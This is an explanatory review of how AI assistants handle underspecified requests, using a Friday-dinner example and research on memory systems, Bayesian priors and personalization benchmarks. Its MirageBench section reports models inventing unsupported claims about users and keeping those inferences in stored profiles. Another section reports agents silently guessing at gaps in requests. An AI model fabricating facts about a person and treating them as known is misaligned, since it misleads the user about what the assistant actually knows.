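# How AI assistants fill gaps in requests: personal history, typical preferences, variety or a question, and the risk of entrenching habits

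## What an assistant must do when a request leaves something out

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out requests made in ordinary language, such as drafting a letter, planning a trip or buying something. People rarely spell out these requests in full. A request is underspecified when it leaves open something the assistant has to settle to carry it out well. The assistant can use what it knows about the person, use what it knows about people in general, deliberately try something different, or ask.

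Suppose a person types "order me dinner for Friday". The assistant has a record of their last ten Friday orders, which were eight Thai, one pizza and one Indian. It also has figures for the whole population, in which 20% of Friday orders are Thai, 50% are pizza and 30% are Indian.

The assistant could order Thai based on personal history, meaning whatever the system has recorded or inferred about this person from past choices and conversations. It could order pizza based on a population prior, an estimate of what a person wants drawn from what people in general want or from what a model learned in training. It could order Ethiopian, which this person has never had on a Friday, as deliberate variety (engineers call it exploration). This means choosing something other than the current best guess, either to learn from the result or to broaden what the person tries. Or it could ask a clarifying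 question, "Thai again, or something else?", before spending any money.

If the proportions in the person's order record hold for the coming Friday, Thai is the wrong dinner two times in ten and pizza nine times in ten. For a stranger with no record, pizza is wrong only half the time, and no other single guess does better. Thai is therefore a much better guess for this person, provided that they wanted what they ordered.

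Besides the cuisine, the request leaves out the hour, address, budget and number of eaters. The record is probably a better guide to the address than to the food, and it may contain nothing useful about whether a friend is coming, so a sensible assistant might treat these gaps differently.

### Why people leave things out

Nobody could write a complete request. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Borges's story of cartographers whose perfectly accurate map was as large as the empire. Similarly, a prompt that specified every object, shadow and texture in a picture would have to be as detailed as the pixels themselves. People keep useful requests short by including only what matters, but a request fails when they leave out something important.

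A person might leave out the cuisine for several reasons. They may think it is obvious. Someone who has eaten Thai on eight of ten Fridays may feel no more need to say so than they would to a spouse. In that case the person already has an answer in mind, and the record may well contain it. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, calls this kind of gap "underexpressed".

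The person may also not have decided what they want. Ram and colleagues call this gap "indeterminate", meaning that the person would form the missing preference by accepting some alternatives and rejecting others. An open question may not help here. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a personal essay, dislikes the tone of the draft, and has no answer when the assistant asks what tone would be better. The user has to read one draft that is too intimate and another that is too distant before working out that the tone should be emotionally restrained but personally revealing. When Kim and colleagues prompted one model, Llama, to help simulated users discover what they wanted from a drawing, its discovery score fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it mostly asked questions that those users could not answer. The researchers had built the simulated users to have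 this difficulty, so the result illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. Their test with 75 real people is stronger evidence. Those who worked with a model trained to offer options when wishes were vague were more satisfied and finished sooner.

A third possibility is that the person knows what would be right but cannot put it into words. Ram and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "we can know more than we can tell." For example, a person might want a meal that is "not heavy, but not sad either", and would recognise it on a menu.

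The distinction matters because a record of past orders can supply the answer outright only if the person has one and left it out as obvious. If the person is undecided, the record can only help predict what they will choose. Wishes that people can't put into words are a harder case, because past choices can reveal some of them. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models that learned directly from people's judgments of 2.8 million texts with models that had to use criteria someone could state in words or check with a program. The models that learned from the judgments predicted preferences better in all seven fields, which ranged from mathematics to fiction. But these were the shared tastes of editors, juries and voters, and the researchers' equation puts personal preference in the same term as noise. The researchers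 also had 317 million judgments to learn from, far more evidence than ten takeaway orders provide about one person's unspoken taste.

A person may also have no preference about what the request leaves out. Ram and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of gap, which any reasonable choice would fill. For that person, all four responses to the dinner request work equally well, except that asking a question wastes their time.

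An assistant cannot see directly which of these people it is dealing with, and it may not notice that anything is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes underspecified requests from ambiguous ones. The wording of an ambiguous request allows more than one reading, as when "remind me about dinner on Friday" may mean a reminder on Friday or a dinner on Friday. An underspecified request reads clearly, so a model can fill in the missing value without asking and answer confidently. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for sources and write up answers, agents most often responded to an underspecified query by carrying on without any sign of having noticed the gap. Agents that did notice usually stated an assumption and went ahead instead of asking. The unnoticed gaps may have been the mild ones, where a plausible guess was easy to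 make. Still, these systems seem mostly to guess silently unless told otherwise.

### Sunstein's three ways of settling it

An assistant that fills a gap without asking has set a default, which is what happens if the person says nothing further. Much of contract law consists of similar rules for what happens when the parties are silent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, compared three ways of handling silence that closely match the options for the dinner order. An impersonal default treats everyone alike, which here means ordering pizza. Active choosing has no default and requires people to decide for themselves, as a clarifying question does. A personalized default follows the person's own past choices, or those of similar people, which here means ordering Thai.

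The choice matters because defaults tend to stick. In Sunstein's best-known example, about 12% of people consent to organ donation in Germany, where they must opt in, and 99.9% in Austria, where the law presumes consent unless they opt out. He gives three reasons: people put off changing the default, take it as a recommendation from someone sensible, and measure losses relative to it. A clear preference overcomes these effects. When a British savings plan set its default contribution at an unusually high 12% of income, only about a quarter of employees were still at that rate after a year.

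In the dinner example, this suggests that people will use a cancel button only for large mistakes. Someone who cannot face another green curry will cancel it, but someone who would have slightly preferred Indian food will probably eat the curry.

Sunstein compares the three approaches by two measures, the cost of deciding (time, effort, the annoyance of having to choose) and the cost of error (ending up with the wrong thing). He thinks no approach wins in the abstract, but he does commit himself to four propositions:

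1. Impersonal defaults are generally better than active choosing when the matter is confusing and unfamiliar, when people would rather not choose, and when they do not differ in any way that matters.
2. Active choosing is generally better than impersonal defaults when whoever sets the default lacks information, when the matter is familiar, when people like to choose, and when they do differ.
3. Personalized defaults are generally better than impersonal ones when people differ.
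4. Personalized defaults, if accurate, have significant advantages over active choosing, at least where people can trust whoever sets them and are free to opt out.

Dinner is familiar and tastes vary, so on this account pizza for everyone is a poor default. The fourth proposition favours ordering Thai over asking, but that depends mostly on its condition "if accurate". Sunstein's examples of accurate guesses are spouses who order for one another in restaurants and close friends who know what to suggest. He thinks that having to make an active choice every time would make life close to intolerable, but he warns in a footnote that people often make significant mistakes about what their family and friends like. A spouse also has far more to go on than an assistant with ten rows of order data, including how the other person reacts when the food arrives.

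Sunstein concedes in a footnote that personalized defaults do not promote learning, and that active choosing is better in that respect. Someone whose Thai food arrives by default every Friday never has to consider whether they would now prefer something else.

Deliberate variety, in which the assistant orders a dish it predicts the person will like less than another it could order, is a fourth option beyond Sunstein's three. Both kinds of default act on the best guess available, and active choosing hands the decision back to the person. Sunstein comes close to the fourth option when he remarks that friends may assume a person will want "the same kinds of variety" they have enjoyed before, but that is still a prediction from history, so someone who has always rotated between cuisines gets rotation. An assistant that orders Ethiopian for a habitual Thai eater accepts a higher chance of error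 this Friday so that the person or the system may learn something. That trade can be worthwhile only if one counts errors over many Fridays or values the learning itself.

### How an assistant comes to have a history of someone

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Memory is the part of an assistant that stores personal history and brings it into later conversations. Designs vary, and Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, survey a great many of them, but the common kind works roughly like this:

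1. **Extract.** During a conversation or afterwards, the system picks out something that looks worth keeping and writes a short note, such as "User likes Thai food".
2. **Store.** It saves the note outside the model, often as plain text in a database, where it may later merge the note with others, correct it or drop it.
3. **Retrieve.** When a new request comes in, the system searches the notes for any that bear on it, for instance by similarity of meaning.
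4. **Insert.** It adds those notes to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The model now reads "order me dinner for Friday" together with "User likes Thai food".

Some designs instead store the information in the model's internal states or weights, which Han and colleagues describe as harder to inspect and edit.

The note can easily contain less information than the record behind it. "User likes Thai food" leaves out the pizza, the Indian meal and the count of eight in ten. It also doesn't show whether the person chose Thai eagerly or for want of anything better. This seems to be a general weakness, as Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment.

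Memory is now an ordinary consumer feature. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives an example much like the dinner one, in which a person once mentioned liking Thai food and ChatGPT may take that into account the next time they ask what to have for lunch. The feature began in April 2024 with notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, mostly on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, the company has since moved to a background process that reviews past chats and keeps its picture of the person up to date, partly to fix outdated notes. In OpenAI's example, a user back home in California asks for late take-out and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore because of an old trip there. Anthropic's Claude also saves notes on its own as people chat, and *Use Claude’s chat search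 and memory to build on previous context* says that this is on by default for individual plans.

People can, within limits, read and correct what these systems store about them. Claude's settings list every topic it has saved. But according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary that users see may omit details, and the sources listed under a response may not include everything that shaped it.

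*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what such a memory contains. Eighty ChatGPT users obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it to the researchers. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, 2,050 in all. The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, about 4%. The system had created the rest without any request that the search could detect.

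A keyword search will miss people who asked using different wording, and perhaps those who asked in other languages, since the trigger words the paper lists are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in another language. So 96% is probably a little high. But even if the search missed as many requests as it found, the system would have started 92% of the entries. As Dash and colleagues acknowledge, the sample is also small, comes mainly from the United States and Europe, and covers one company's product, which may change. The product already uses a newer background process that depends even less on people asking, so the share of memories that users initiate has probably fallen.

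The entries bear directly on defaults because 52% held psychological information, and 73% of those recorded a desire. A language model acting as judge rated 77% of all entries as directly stated or paraphrased from the person's history and another 14% as logical inferences. The remaining 9% had weak support or none. In one weakly supported case, a user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a fair guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend, and the note doesn't show that it was a guess.

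Some of the evidence for faithfulness is also circular. On average, 84% of the words in a memory entry appeared in the person's full history, but that history included earlier memory entries. The message that triggered the entry contained 47% of its words on average. Dash and colleagues read the higher figure for the full history as a sign that old memories may influence new ones.

### Where the four policies part

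People can agree that this person usually eats Thai on Fridays and still disagree about what an assistant may conclude from it. Eight Thai orders could show a real liking, or only that the Thai place delivers late. They could also come from state dependence, in which choosing something makes a person more likely to choose it again, apart from any prior liking. The case for ordering Thai depends on past choices being good evidence of what the person wants now. The case for asking depends on this much less. Asking is worthwhile when the value of information (how much better the expected outcome becomes if the assistant learns the answer before it acts) exceeds the bother of asking. Even a reliable record can be the wrong thing to use, for example when a guest with a peanut allergy is coming. Over-personalization is the use of personal history where it is irrelevant, repetitive or harmful to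 the answer.

An assistant that acts on the record every Friday also adds to it. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's choices influence the behaviour it then learns from. Whether such loops narrow what people choose is an empirical question, and much of the case for deliberate variety depends on the answer. Ordering the most popular dish instead would not lock this person into Thai, though it might push everyone towards pizza.

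If a loop makes the Thai habit more persistent than it would otherwise have been, that is habit entrenchment. It may also be preference shaping, which means causing a person's preferences to differ from what they would otherwise have been. After a year of automatic curry, someone might order Thai more reliably while liking it exactly as much as before, or might have lost the taste for anything else, and the order history would look the same in both cases.

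Better design might prevent some of this, but it would have to account for the fact that the record includes the assistant's choices as well as the person's. If the assistant orders Thai for the next ten Fridays and the person eats it every time, the record will show Thai on eighteen of twenty Fridays, even though the person chose dinner on only ten of them.

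## The case for using the person's own history

People who know someone well don't ask them about everything. A friend picking up dinner remembers who hates coriander, and Sunstein used spouses and close friends as his models for a good personalized default. Those who favour personal history want assistants to work the same way. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, calls the data from past interactions a "front-loaded prior" because the assistant starts each task with a picture of the person. Two people who type the same dinner request can then rightly get different meals.

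Supporters also think that questions burden people more than they seem to. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, point out that an assistant can complete a task correctly and still wear its user down with repeated questions and needless confirmations. Answering one question about Friday's dinner takes a few seconds, but answering questions about every meal, taxi and haircut would leave the person with much of the work they were trying to get rid of. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *iPrefBench* that an agent that asks for what the history already shows "defeats the purpose of autonomy".

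The most ambitious argument is that people differ too much for any single default. In a position paper from June, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses it to criticize how companies usually train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model to score well on a single measure fitted to everyone's judgments. If 60% of them prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, and two people in five get something they like less. The same person may also be in the minority on formality and on level of detail. If three such preferences each split 60–40 independently, only about 22% of people would side with the majority on all three, so a model trained to suit the average user would go against most people's preferences on at least one.

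Gârbacea claims that personalization would help people with unusual tastes without making things worse for anyone else, but this holds only if the guesses are right. Someone who loves pizza but has only ever ordered Thai, for a visiting friend, would do better with the default than with a guess based on their order history. Gârbacea also cites Arrow's theorem, that no method of combining people's rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but concedes that its formal conditions do not carry over directly to training language models. The argument rests instead on the fact that people's preferences differ.

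One objection is that preferences shift too much with mood and context to be worth learning. Gârbacea replies that some shift much more than others. A person's preferred style of conversation is fairly stable, for example, while tolerance for risk depends on the occasion. A system should therefore treat them differently rather than give up on learning preferences. That seems right, but the assistant still has to work out which kind of preference it is dealing with.

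Gârbacea makes a larger concession about "value lock-in". An assistant that satisfies current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads people to reconsider them, so that alternatives never come up. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which keeps facts and safety rules the same for everyone, lets style and tone vary, and adds some exposure to different views. The boundary depends mainly on whether a choice affects other people. Friday dinner for one affects nobody else, so the assistant may personalize it freely, yet it is the sort of choice in which a person could get stuck. Only the exposure requirement would help there, and Gârbacea does not specify how much exposure is enough.

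### How much ten dinners should count

An assistant can use Bayesian updating to work out how far to trust a particular record. It starts with what would be reasonable to believe about a stranger, then revises that as evidence about this person comes in. For a choice among a few options, this is a matter of counting. The assistant acts as if the person had already placed a handful of orders in the same proportions as the population, then adds the person's real orders.

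Suppose the population is worth five imaginary orders. At 20% Thai, 50% pizza and 30% Indian, that makes 1 Thai, 2.5 pizzas and 1.5 Indian meals. The real record adds 8 Thai, 1 pizza and 1 Indian:

chance of Thai = (1 + 8) / (5 + 10) = 9/15 = 60%

Thai is still the best guess by a wide margin, but it would now be wrong four times in ten, rather than two in ten as in the raw record, because a pattern in only ten orders could be partly luck.

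With a shorter record, the best guess can change:

| Real orders so far | Thai | Pizza | Indian | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 30% | Pizza |
| 1 Thai | 33% | 42% | 25% | Pizza |
| 2 Thai | 43% | 36% | 21% | Thai |
| 8 Thai, 1 pizza, 1 Indian | 60% | 23% | 17% | Thai |

The assistant should still choose pizza after one Thai order, but switch to Thai after two. After *n* real orders, the person's own record gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + 5) in the estimate, and the population's preferences get the rest. The record's weight therefore grows from a sixth after one order to two-thirds after ten.

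The figure of five imaginary orders is an assumption about how much people's tastes differ. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) describes the standard way to estimate it from data, which is to fit a model to many past users and learn both the typical preferences and the spread around them. The population should count for many imaginary orders if everyone has similar tastes, because ten odd-looking orders would then probably be a fluke, and for few if tastes vary widely. A delivery company could check the figure by measuring what share of people who have ordered Thai once order it again next time. Five imaginary orders imply 33%, and fifty imply 22%. For this person, Thai stays ahead of pizza unless the population counts for more than 23 orders.

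Some systems already work on this principle. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) built one called CAPE for people with no history. It learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, then updates its estimate as the new user answers questions. It reached 80.8% agreement with users' true preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error).

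Cruder methods don't take the wider population into account. A baseline prompt in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) instructs the model to treat any value a user frequently chose as their preference, without defining "frequently". *PersonalAlign* (2026) distinguishes degrees of repetition. Under its instructions for data labellers, a user must spell out a rare request, needs only a few words for a repeated one, and needs none for a near-identical routine.

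Counting past orders has its own weaknesses. It gives an order from three years ago the same weight as last Friday's, and a meal ordered for a visiting friend the same weight as one eaten alone. It also can't distinguish what the person likes from what they order out of habit.

### Memory as beliefs about the person now

The strongest current case for using a person's own history is in *HabitusMem*, a November 2026 paper by Lu, Guo and colleagues from an Abu Dhabi university and the Chinese company Alibaba. They argue that most memory systems store what a person said or did and leave the model to work out what is still true. Their system instead stores conclusions about what the person wants now. Its name comes from *habitus*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for lasting dispositions that past experience forms and new experience can revise.

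Each record contains a claim about the person, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations where it applies) and its status. The status may be active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the person asked the assistant to stop using it. For the dinner example, a record might read "Prefers Thai on Fridays; evidence: eight of the last ten Friday orders; scope: dinner for one; status: active", which is much more useful than "User likes Thai food".

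The theory behind the design extends the dinner calculation. In simplified form:

new belief about tastes now ∝ (chance of the latest observation, given those tastes) × (old belief, adjusted for how tastes may have changed)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Adding up orders covers the first bracket but doesn't adjust for change, so an old order always keeps its full weight. Lu and colleagues use the equation only as a guide to what a record should contain. Their system doesn't calculate probabilities, and a language model writes the beliefs in words.

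The system keeps the raw log of past interactions. When a request arrives, a small model called the writer reads the request and as much of the log as fits, then writes down the beliefs relevant to the request. A larger model, the agent, reads these beliefs and acts. The writer starts again from the log whenever the history or the request changes, so a mistake in one set of beliefs doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. Lu and colleagues trained the writer on four tasks: writing beliefs from a history, revising them as new material arrives, selecting those that matter for a question, and selecting those that matter for an action.

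One of their cases closely resembles the dinner request. A user asks the assistant to buy food for her dog Bao for delivery to her home, without naming a brand, flavour, size or address. The records supply the brand (ZIWI), the flavour (chicken), the size (one kilogram) and the address. They also show that she had put the beef flavour in her basket because she planned to switch. The shop has only beef in stock, and the user tells the assistant to decide. It bought the beef in all four trials.

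Lu and colleagues tested the system with two agents, Qwen and DeepSeek, on two benchmarks. PersonaMem-v2 has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about what to tell a particular user, given a long history. In *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents run vaguely described errands, such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, for 56 fictional users with more than 2,000 preferences. The table gives scores out of 100. "Best rival" is the highest score in each column among five other compact memory systems.

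| What the agent could read | Questions, Qwen | Questions, DeepSeek | Errands, Qwen | Errands, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 45 | 27 | 9 | 8 |
| Best rival memory | 49 | 44 | 31 | 32 |
| HabitusMem | 54 | 48 | 33 | 36 |
| Full history | 57 | 53 | 34 | 31 |
| The user's true preferences | – | – | 33 | 38 |

The jump from the first row to the others is good evidence that history matters, at least when researchers have written the users' histories to contain their preferences. HabitusMem beats its rivals in every column. The full history does better on the questions, but it takes about 62 times as much text. When the agents had to write answers instead of picking them, a language model judge scored HabitusMem higher than the full history with both agents.

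It is less clear that the gains came from the belief format. Lu and colleagues trained the writer on the training portion of PersonaMem-v2, which probably helped it on that benchmark's questions. They also trained a version that wrote plain notes without evidence, scope or status. It scored only 1.3 points lower on the questions with Qwen and 1.9 points lower with DeepSeek, and with Qwen it succeeded in all four trials on 17% of the errands, compared with 13% for the full format. Hiding the request from the writer reduced accuracy on the questions far more, from 54% to 40% with Qwen and from 48% to 34% with DeepSeek. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from picking out what matters for the task.

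### How well current models use a history

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), released in August, is a broader and harder test than its predecessor. It gives a model access to a user's activity across three social networks, a chatbot, an AI companion and a calendar. The model has to answer questions, rank posts, draft messages and decide when to speak up unprompted, and some tasks check whether it leaves out personal facts when it should. The histories are based on more than a million records of what people on social media liked, watched or skipped over 30 days.

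The best overall score was 53.7%, from Claude Opus 4.8 searching the files with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% when it read the entire history. The overall score combines very different skills, so the individual task scores are more informative. On ordinary personalized answers, GPT-5.5 scored 57.7% with a short written summary of the user and only 46.6% with the full history, which supports the idea of a compact memory. No system scored above 35.3 out of 100 on the task closest to predicting next Friday's dinner, which was ranking 16 posts to put the one the user would engage with next at the top.

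Jiang and colleagues also traced how interests changed. Of 1,554 sustained patterns of interest, 77% kept recurring, 13% faded, 8% were emerging and 1% were brief bursts. This seems to favour using history, since most interests lasted. But a month is a short time to track interests, and the dataset protects privacy by combining the activity of about ten similar people into each "user". This could hide a change in one person's interests if the others' stayed the same.

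Some memory systems handled the changes better than others. When an interest had expired, GPT-5.5 with a written summary still relied on it in 25.7% of its answers. With Mem0, a commercial product that retrieves stored facts by similarity, the figure was 51.4%. A note about planning a cruise still looks relevant to a travel question after the cruise is over.

Ning and colleagues provide more direct evidence of how much a user's history helps. They gave phone agents 130 vague tasks for one fictional user with 3,051 past events, and marked which missing details the history could supply. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, got 35% of those details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events, but did no better with more. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, got 76.3% right with the full history. These are favourable conditions, because the researchers changed the data to make preferences clear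 where the evidence for them was weak or mixed.

Assistants often have the right information about a user but fail to use it well. Chen and colleagues found that agents tended to choose popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user, which in the dinner example means pizza for someone who nearly always orders Thai. When the researchers gave the agents each user's true preferences, scores improved but stayed below 53 out of 100. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) found that even the best systems acted appropriately on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they remembered. In its example, an assistant stores a user's peanut allergy and later recommends a Thai dish without taking the allergy into account.

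Assistants are also still some way from using personal history well enough to ask fewer questions. Li and colleagues simulated four users, modelled on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, over 99 sessions each. The assistants had to learn how each user liked to work with them, including when to ask and when to go ahead. Assistants with a memory that retrieved stored notes did no better than those with no memory. A memory kept in files helped, but it led assistants to apply preferences where they did not belong, such as by carrying a habit from work into personal matters.

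### Gifts and one-off choices

A purchase may reveal little about the buyer's usual taste. Suppose one of the eight Thai dinners was a treat for a friend. Leaving it out lowers the estimate for Thai only from 60% to 57%. In a short record, mistakenly counting such an order can change the best guess. If the person has ordered Thai twice and one order was for the friend, leaving that order out changes the guess from Thai back to pizza.

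One protection is to require repetition. Jiang and colleagues built their users' profiles by giving one point for an explicit action, such as a like, and half a point for a passive one, such as watching a video to the end. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit actions or 50 from passive ones. Eight Thai dinners would not qualify, though paying for a meal is presumably stronger evidence than liking a post. A rule like this screens out a single gift, but not a dinner that someone orders for their mother every Sunday, which is as regular as any preference of their own.

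Belief-based memory deals with such cases by recording whom a choice was for and when it applies. Lu and colleagues tested this with ten pairs of short histories. In one pair, a user says they have "really gotten into jasmine tea lately" and later mentions buying more. They bought it for themselves and loved it in one version, and bought it as a birthday present for their sister in the other. The user then asks what to pick up for themselves at the weekend. In the gift version, the researchers counted jasmine tea as the wrong answer and "something completely new" as the right one.

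The writer noted the gift in all ten cases, but the agents still recommended the gift item, so Qwen got none of the ten right and DeepSeek got one. The answer key is questionable, though, because the user had already said they liked jasmine tea, and buying some for a sister doesn't change that. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows how agents weigh a gift against a known interest, rather than whether they mistake gifts for interests. A fair test of that mistake would use a history that mentions the tea only as a gift.

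Their other probes are cleaner, though each again has only ten questions per condition. In some, a preference applied only when the user was with their partner, and the question was about an evening alone. Qwen followed the limit in all ten cases with full belief records and in seven with plain notes, so recording the scope seems to help. DeepSeek followed it in only two, even with the same full records. When a user had asked the assistant to stop using a preference, the full records always marked it as retracted, yet Qwen answered correctly only once in ten and DeepSeek twice.

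## The case for assuming what most people would want

An assistant that goes by what most people order doesn't store a person's own preferences, so it can't keep using one after being asked to stop. If it orders pizza on Fridays because half of all Friday orders are pizza, someone who used to order Thai every Friday with a former partner doesn't have to find a settings page to keep it from ordering Thai again.

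Assuming what most people would want also requires no stored data about the individual user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found that 28% of ChatGPT's memory entries held personal data as European law defines it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that only about 5% of 7,051 memory updates came from a user's command, which matches the earlier study's finding from a smaller sample. Someone still has to collect data on what people choose, but the assistant needs only the totals.

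Predictability may be the most underrated advantage. Users who know that the assistant orders whatever is most popular can tell when they need to be more specific, so a vegetarian learns to type "vegetarian". With a personalized default, users would first have to work out what the system has stored about them and whether it will use it.

The typical reading also treats people alike, because two people who type the same words get the same dinner suggestion. Language models don't do this reliably once they have information about the person. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, gave five models lists of 100 real restaurants and asked them to pick ten for each of 320 invented people. The prompts included each person's age, income, sex and whether they were local, but no dining history. Even when every prompt gave the same ample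 budget, the restaurants picked for the richest profiles cost $13.30 more per transaction than those picked for the poorest. A single default for everyone would remove that gap, though it would still suit some people much better than others.

Typical preferences can also be a more accurate guide than a short personal history. Most users of personalized systems supply "only a handful of interactions", according to *CoPersona* (Zhang, Bui and Wang, 2026), and in the Bayesian calculation pizza was still the best guess after one Thai order. Real systems can do worse than that calculation because they may give a short record too much weight. *Aplaud* (2026) fits a separate small set of model parameters to each user. When each user's data was cut to 10%, the personalized model became less accurate than one without personalization on both datasets tested. Its accuracy recovered as the data grew.

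However, a thin record can sometimes be useful. In *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation* (2026), personalization improved recommendations even for users with three or fewer past interactions. That system adds a summary of the user's behaviour to a prompt shared across all users, so it still relies mostly on data from other people. The results probably differ because a few data points can improve a guess based on the population but are a poor basis for modelling someone from scratch.

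### What models add to three facts

MirageBench, a test from August 2026, offers evidence of how far personalization can go beyond what an assistant knows about a user. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) created 150 fictional people with 15 attributes each and showed twelve models just three facts about each person. One person, for example, works as a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over the morning coffee. The models then carried out six tasks for each person: write a dating profile, plan a weekend away, write a recommendation letter, choose a $100 birthday gift, describe the person's home, and say what stresses them most.

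Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out 143,616 claims about the users from the responses and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | Enjoys rock climbing, from "I went rock climbing last weekend" | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | May be a night owl, from a message about watching anime at 4am | 32.5% |
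| Stereotype | Relies on what people in a group are supposed to be like | Has a modern, functional apartment, because they are a software engineer | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | Wants to meet someone who shares their passion for adventure | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues call the last two categories combined "over-inference", which averaged 41.6% of claims and ranged from 35% to 49% across the models. A human annotator checked 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

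These labels mean only that a claim lacked evidence, so a "fabricated" claim might be true. The prompt also encouraged guessing by telling the models to "be specific and personalized", and nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts without making things up. Over-inference reached 58% on that task but only 27% for the birthday gift, which is much closer to ordering dinner. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer about the person, the judge marked less than 5% of the inferences as incorrect. Models seem to invent the most when a task needs details they don't have.

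Such inventions matter more if they end up in memory. In a pilot with two of the fictional people, each model updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. Nine of the twelve profiles grew at a nearly steady rate. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, and it removed only 0.4% of its entries per round. Two people are far too few to establish a rate, and the prompt told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them. But the researchers found no case of a model dropping an inference even for that reason. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for the first time for fun.

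This evidence supports caution about personal inferences, but its support for the typical reading is weaker than it seems. MirageBench had no generic assistant for comparison, unlike a later experiment on shopping and advice. The stereotype category is also a kind of typical reading. An assistant that relies on "Software engineers have modern apartments" is guessing about one person from what is supposedly true of a group, just as it would be with "most people want pizza on Friday". The typical reading is safer only while the assistant treats it as a guess. If the assistant orders pizza and then stores "User likes pizza", it creates a false personal history from a fact about the population.

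### Research questions with the details removed

The typical reading did badly on UNDERSPEC-DR, a test of research agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* in which a missing detail could change what the whole answer was about. To find out what people leave out, the paper compared the first and final versions of queries collected from three junior academics over two weeks. In 176 pairs, the final query included something the first had lacked: scope (such as a time, place or population) in 45% of these pairs, precise terminology in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%, with some first queries lacking more than one.

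The researchers then had a model remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand:

- **Scope.** They deleted the limits on a question. One about using nebulized tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the operation.
- **Terminology.** They replaced exact terms with vague ones, so that the species *Duddingtonia flagrans* became "a fungus".
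- **Preferences.** They removed criteria, requested comparisons and instructions about format.

Three agents answered both versions, and a judge model scored every answer against the original question. These are the average scores out of 100 on ResearchQA, the benchmark with the largest losses:

| Removed from the question | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with tools | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 | 61 | 84 |
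| Preferences | 69 | 50 | 76 |
| Scope | 62 | 47 | 68 |
| Terminology | 57 | 45 | 62 |
| All three | 29 | 22 | 33 |

With everything removed, scores fell by 60% to 65% on this benchmark and by 26% to 53% on the other two. The citations stayed about as accurate as before, but the agents had answered different questions. For example, the tonsillectomy answer shifted towards people coughing up blood from their lungs.

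The bottom row is a harsh test, since a human librarian would also struggle with a question that had lost every important detail. The preferences row is more encouraging than it looks, because only 27 of the 500 ResearchQA questions had any preferences to remove. On the other benchmarks, removing them changed average scores by less than three points. The scoring may have rewarded content more than presentation, but the result makes sense because most readers probably want a similar sort of report. An assistant can't work out a missing fact, such as the name of the fungus, from what most readers want.

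When the question was missing all three kinds of information, DR Tulu and Tongyi asked for clarification in at most 2% of runs on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18%. Depending on the agent and benchmark, the agents stated an assumption and went ahead in 6% to 51% of runs, and showed no sign of detecting the gap in the remaining 48% to 93%.

The researchers also traced where the words in each search came from. When the question had less detail, a smaller share came from the user, and a larger share didn't appear in the question, the earlier searches or the documents found so far. They attribute those words to the model's training. Part of the shift is probably mechanical, since a vaguer question has fewer useful words to copy. But the agent still had to add search terms of its own, and these weren't based on a survey of what most researchers want to know.

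### Population shares and learned priors

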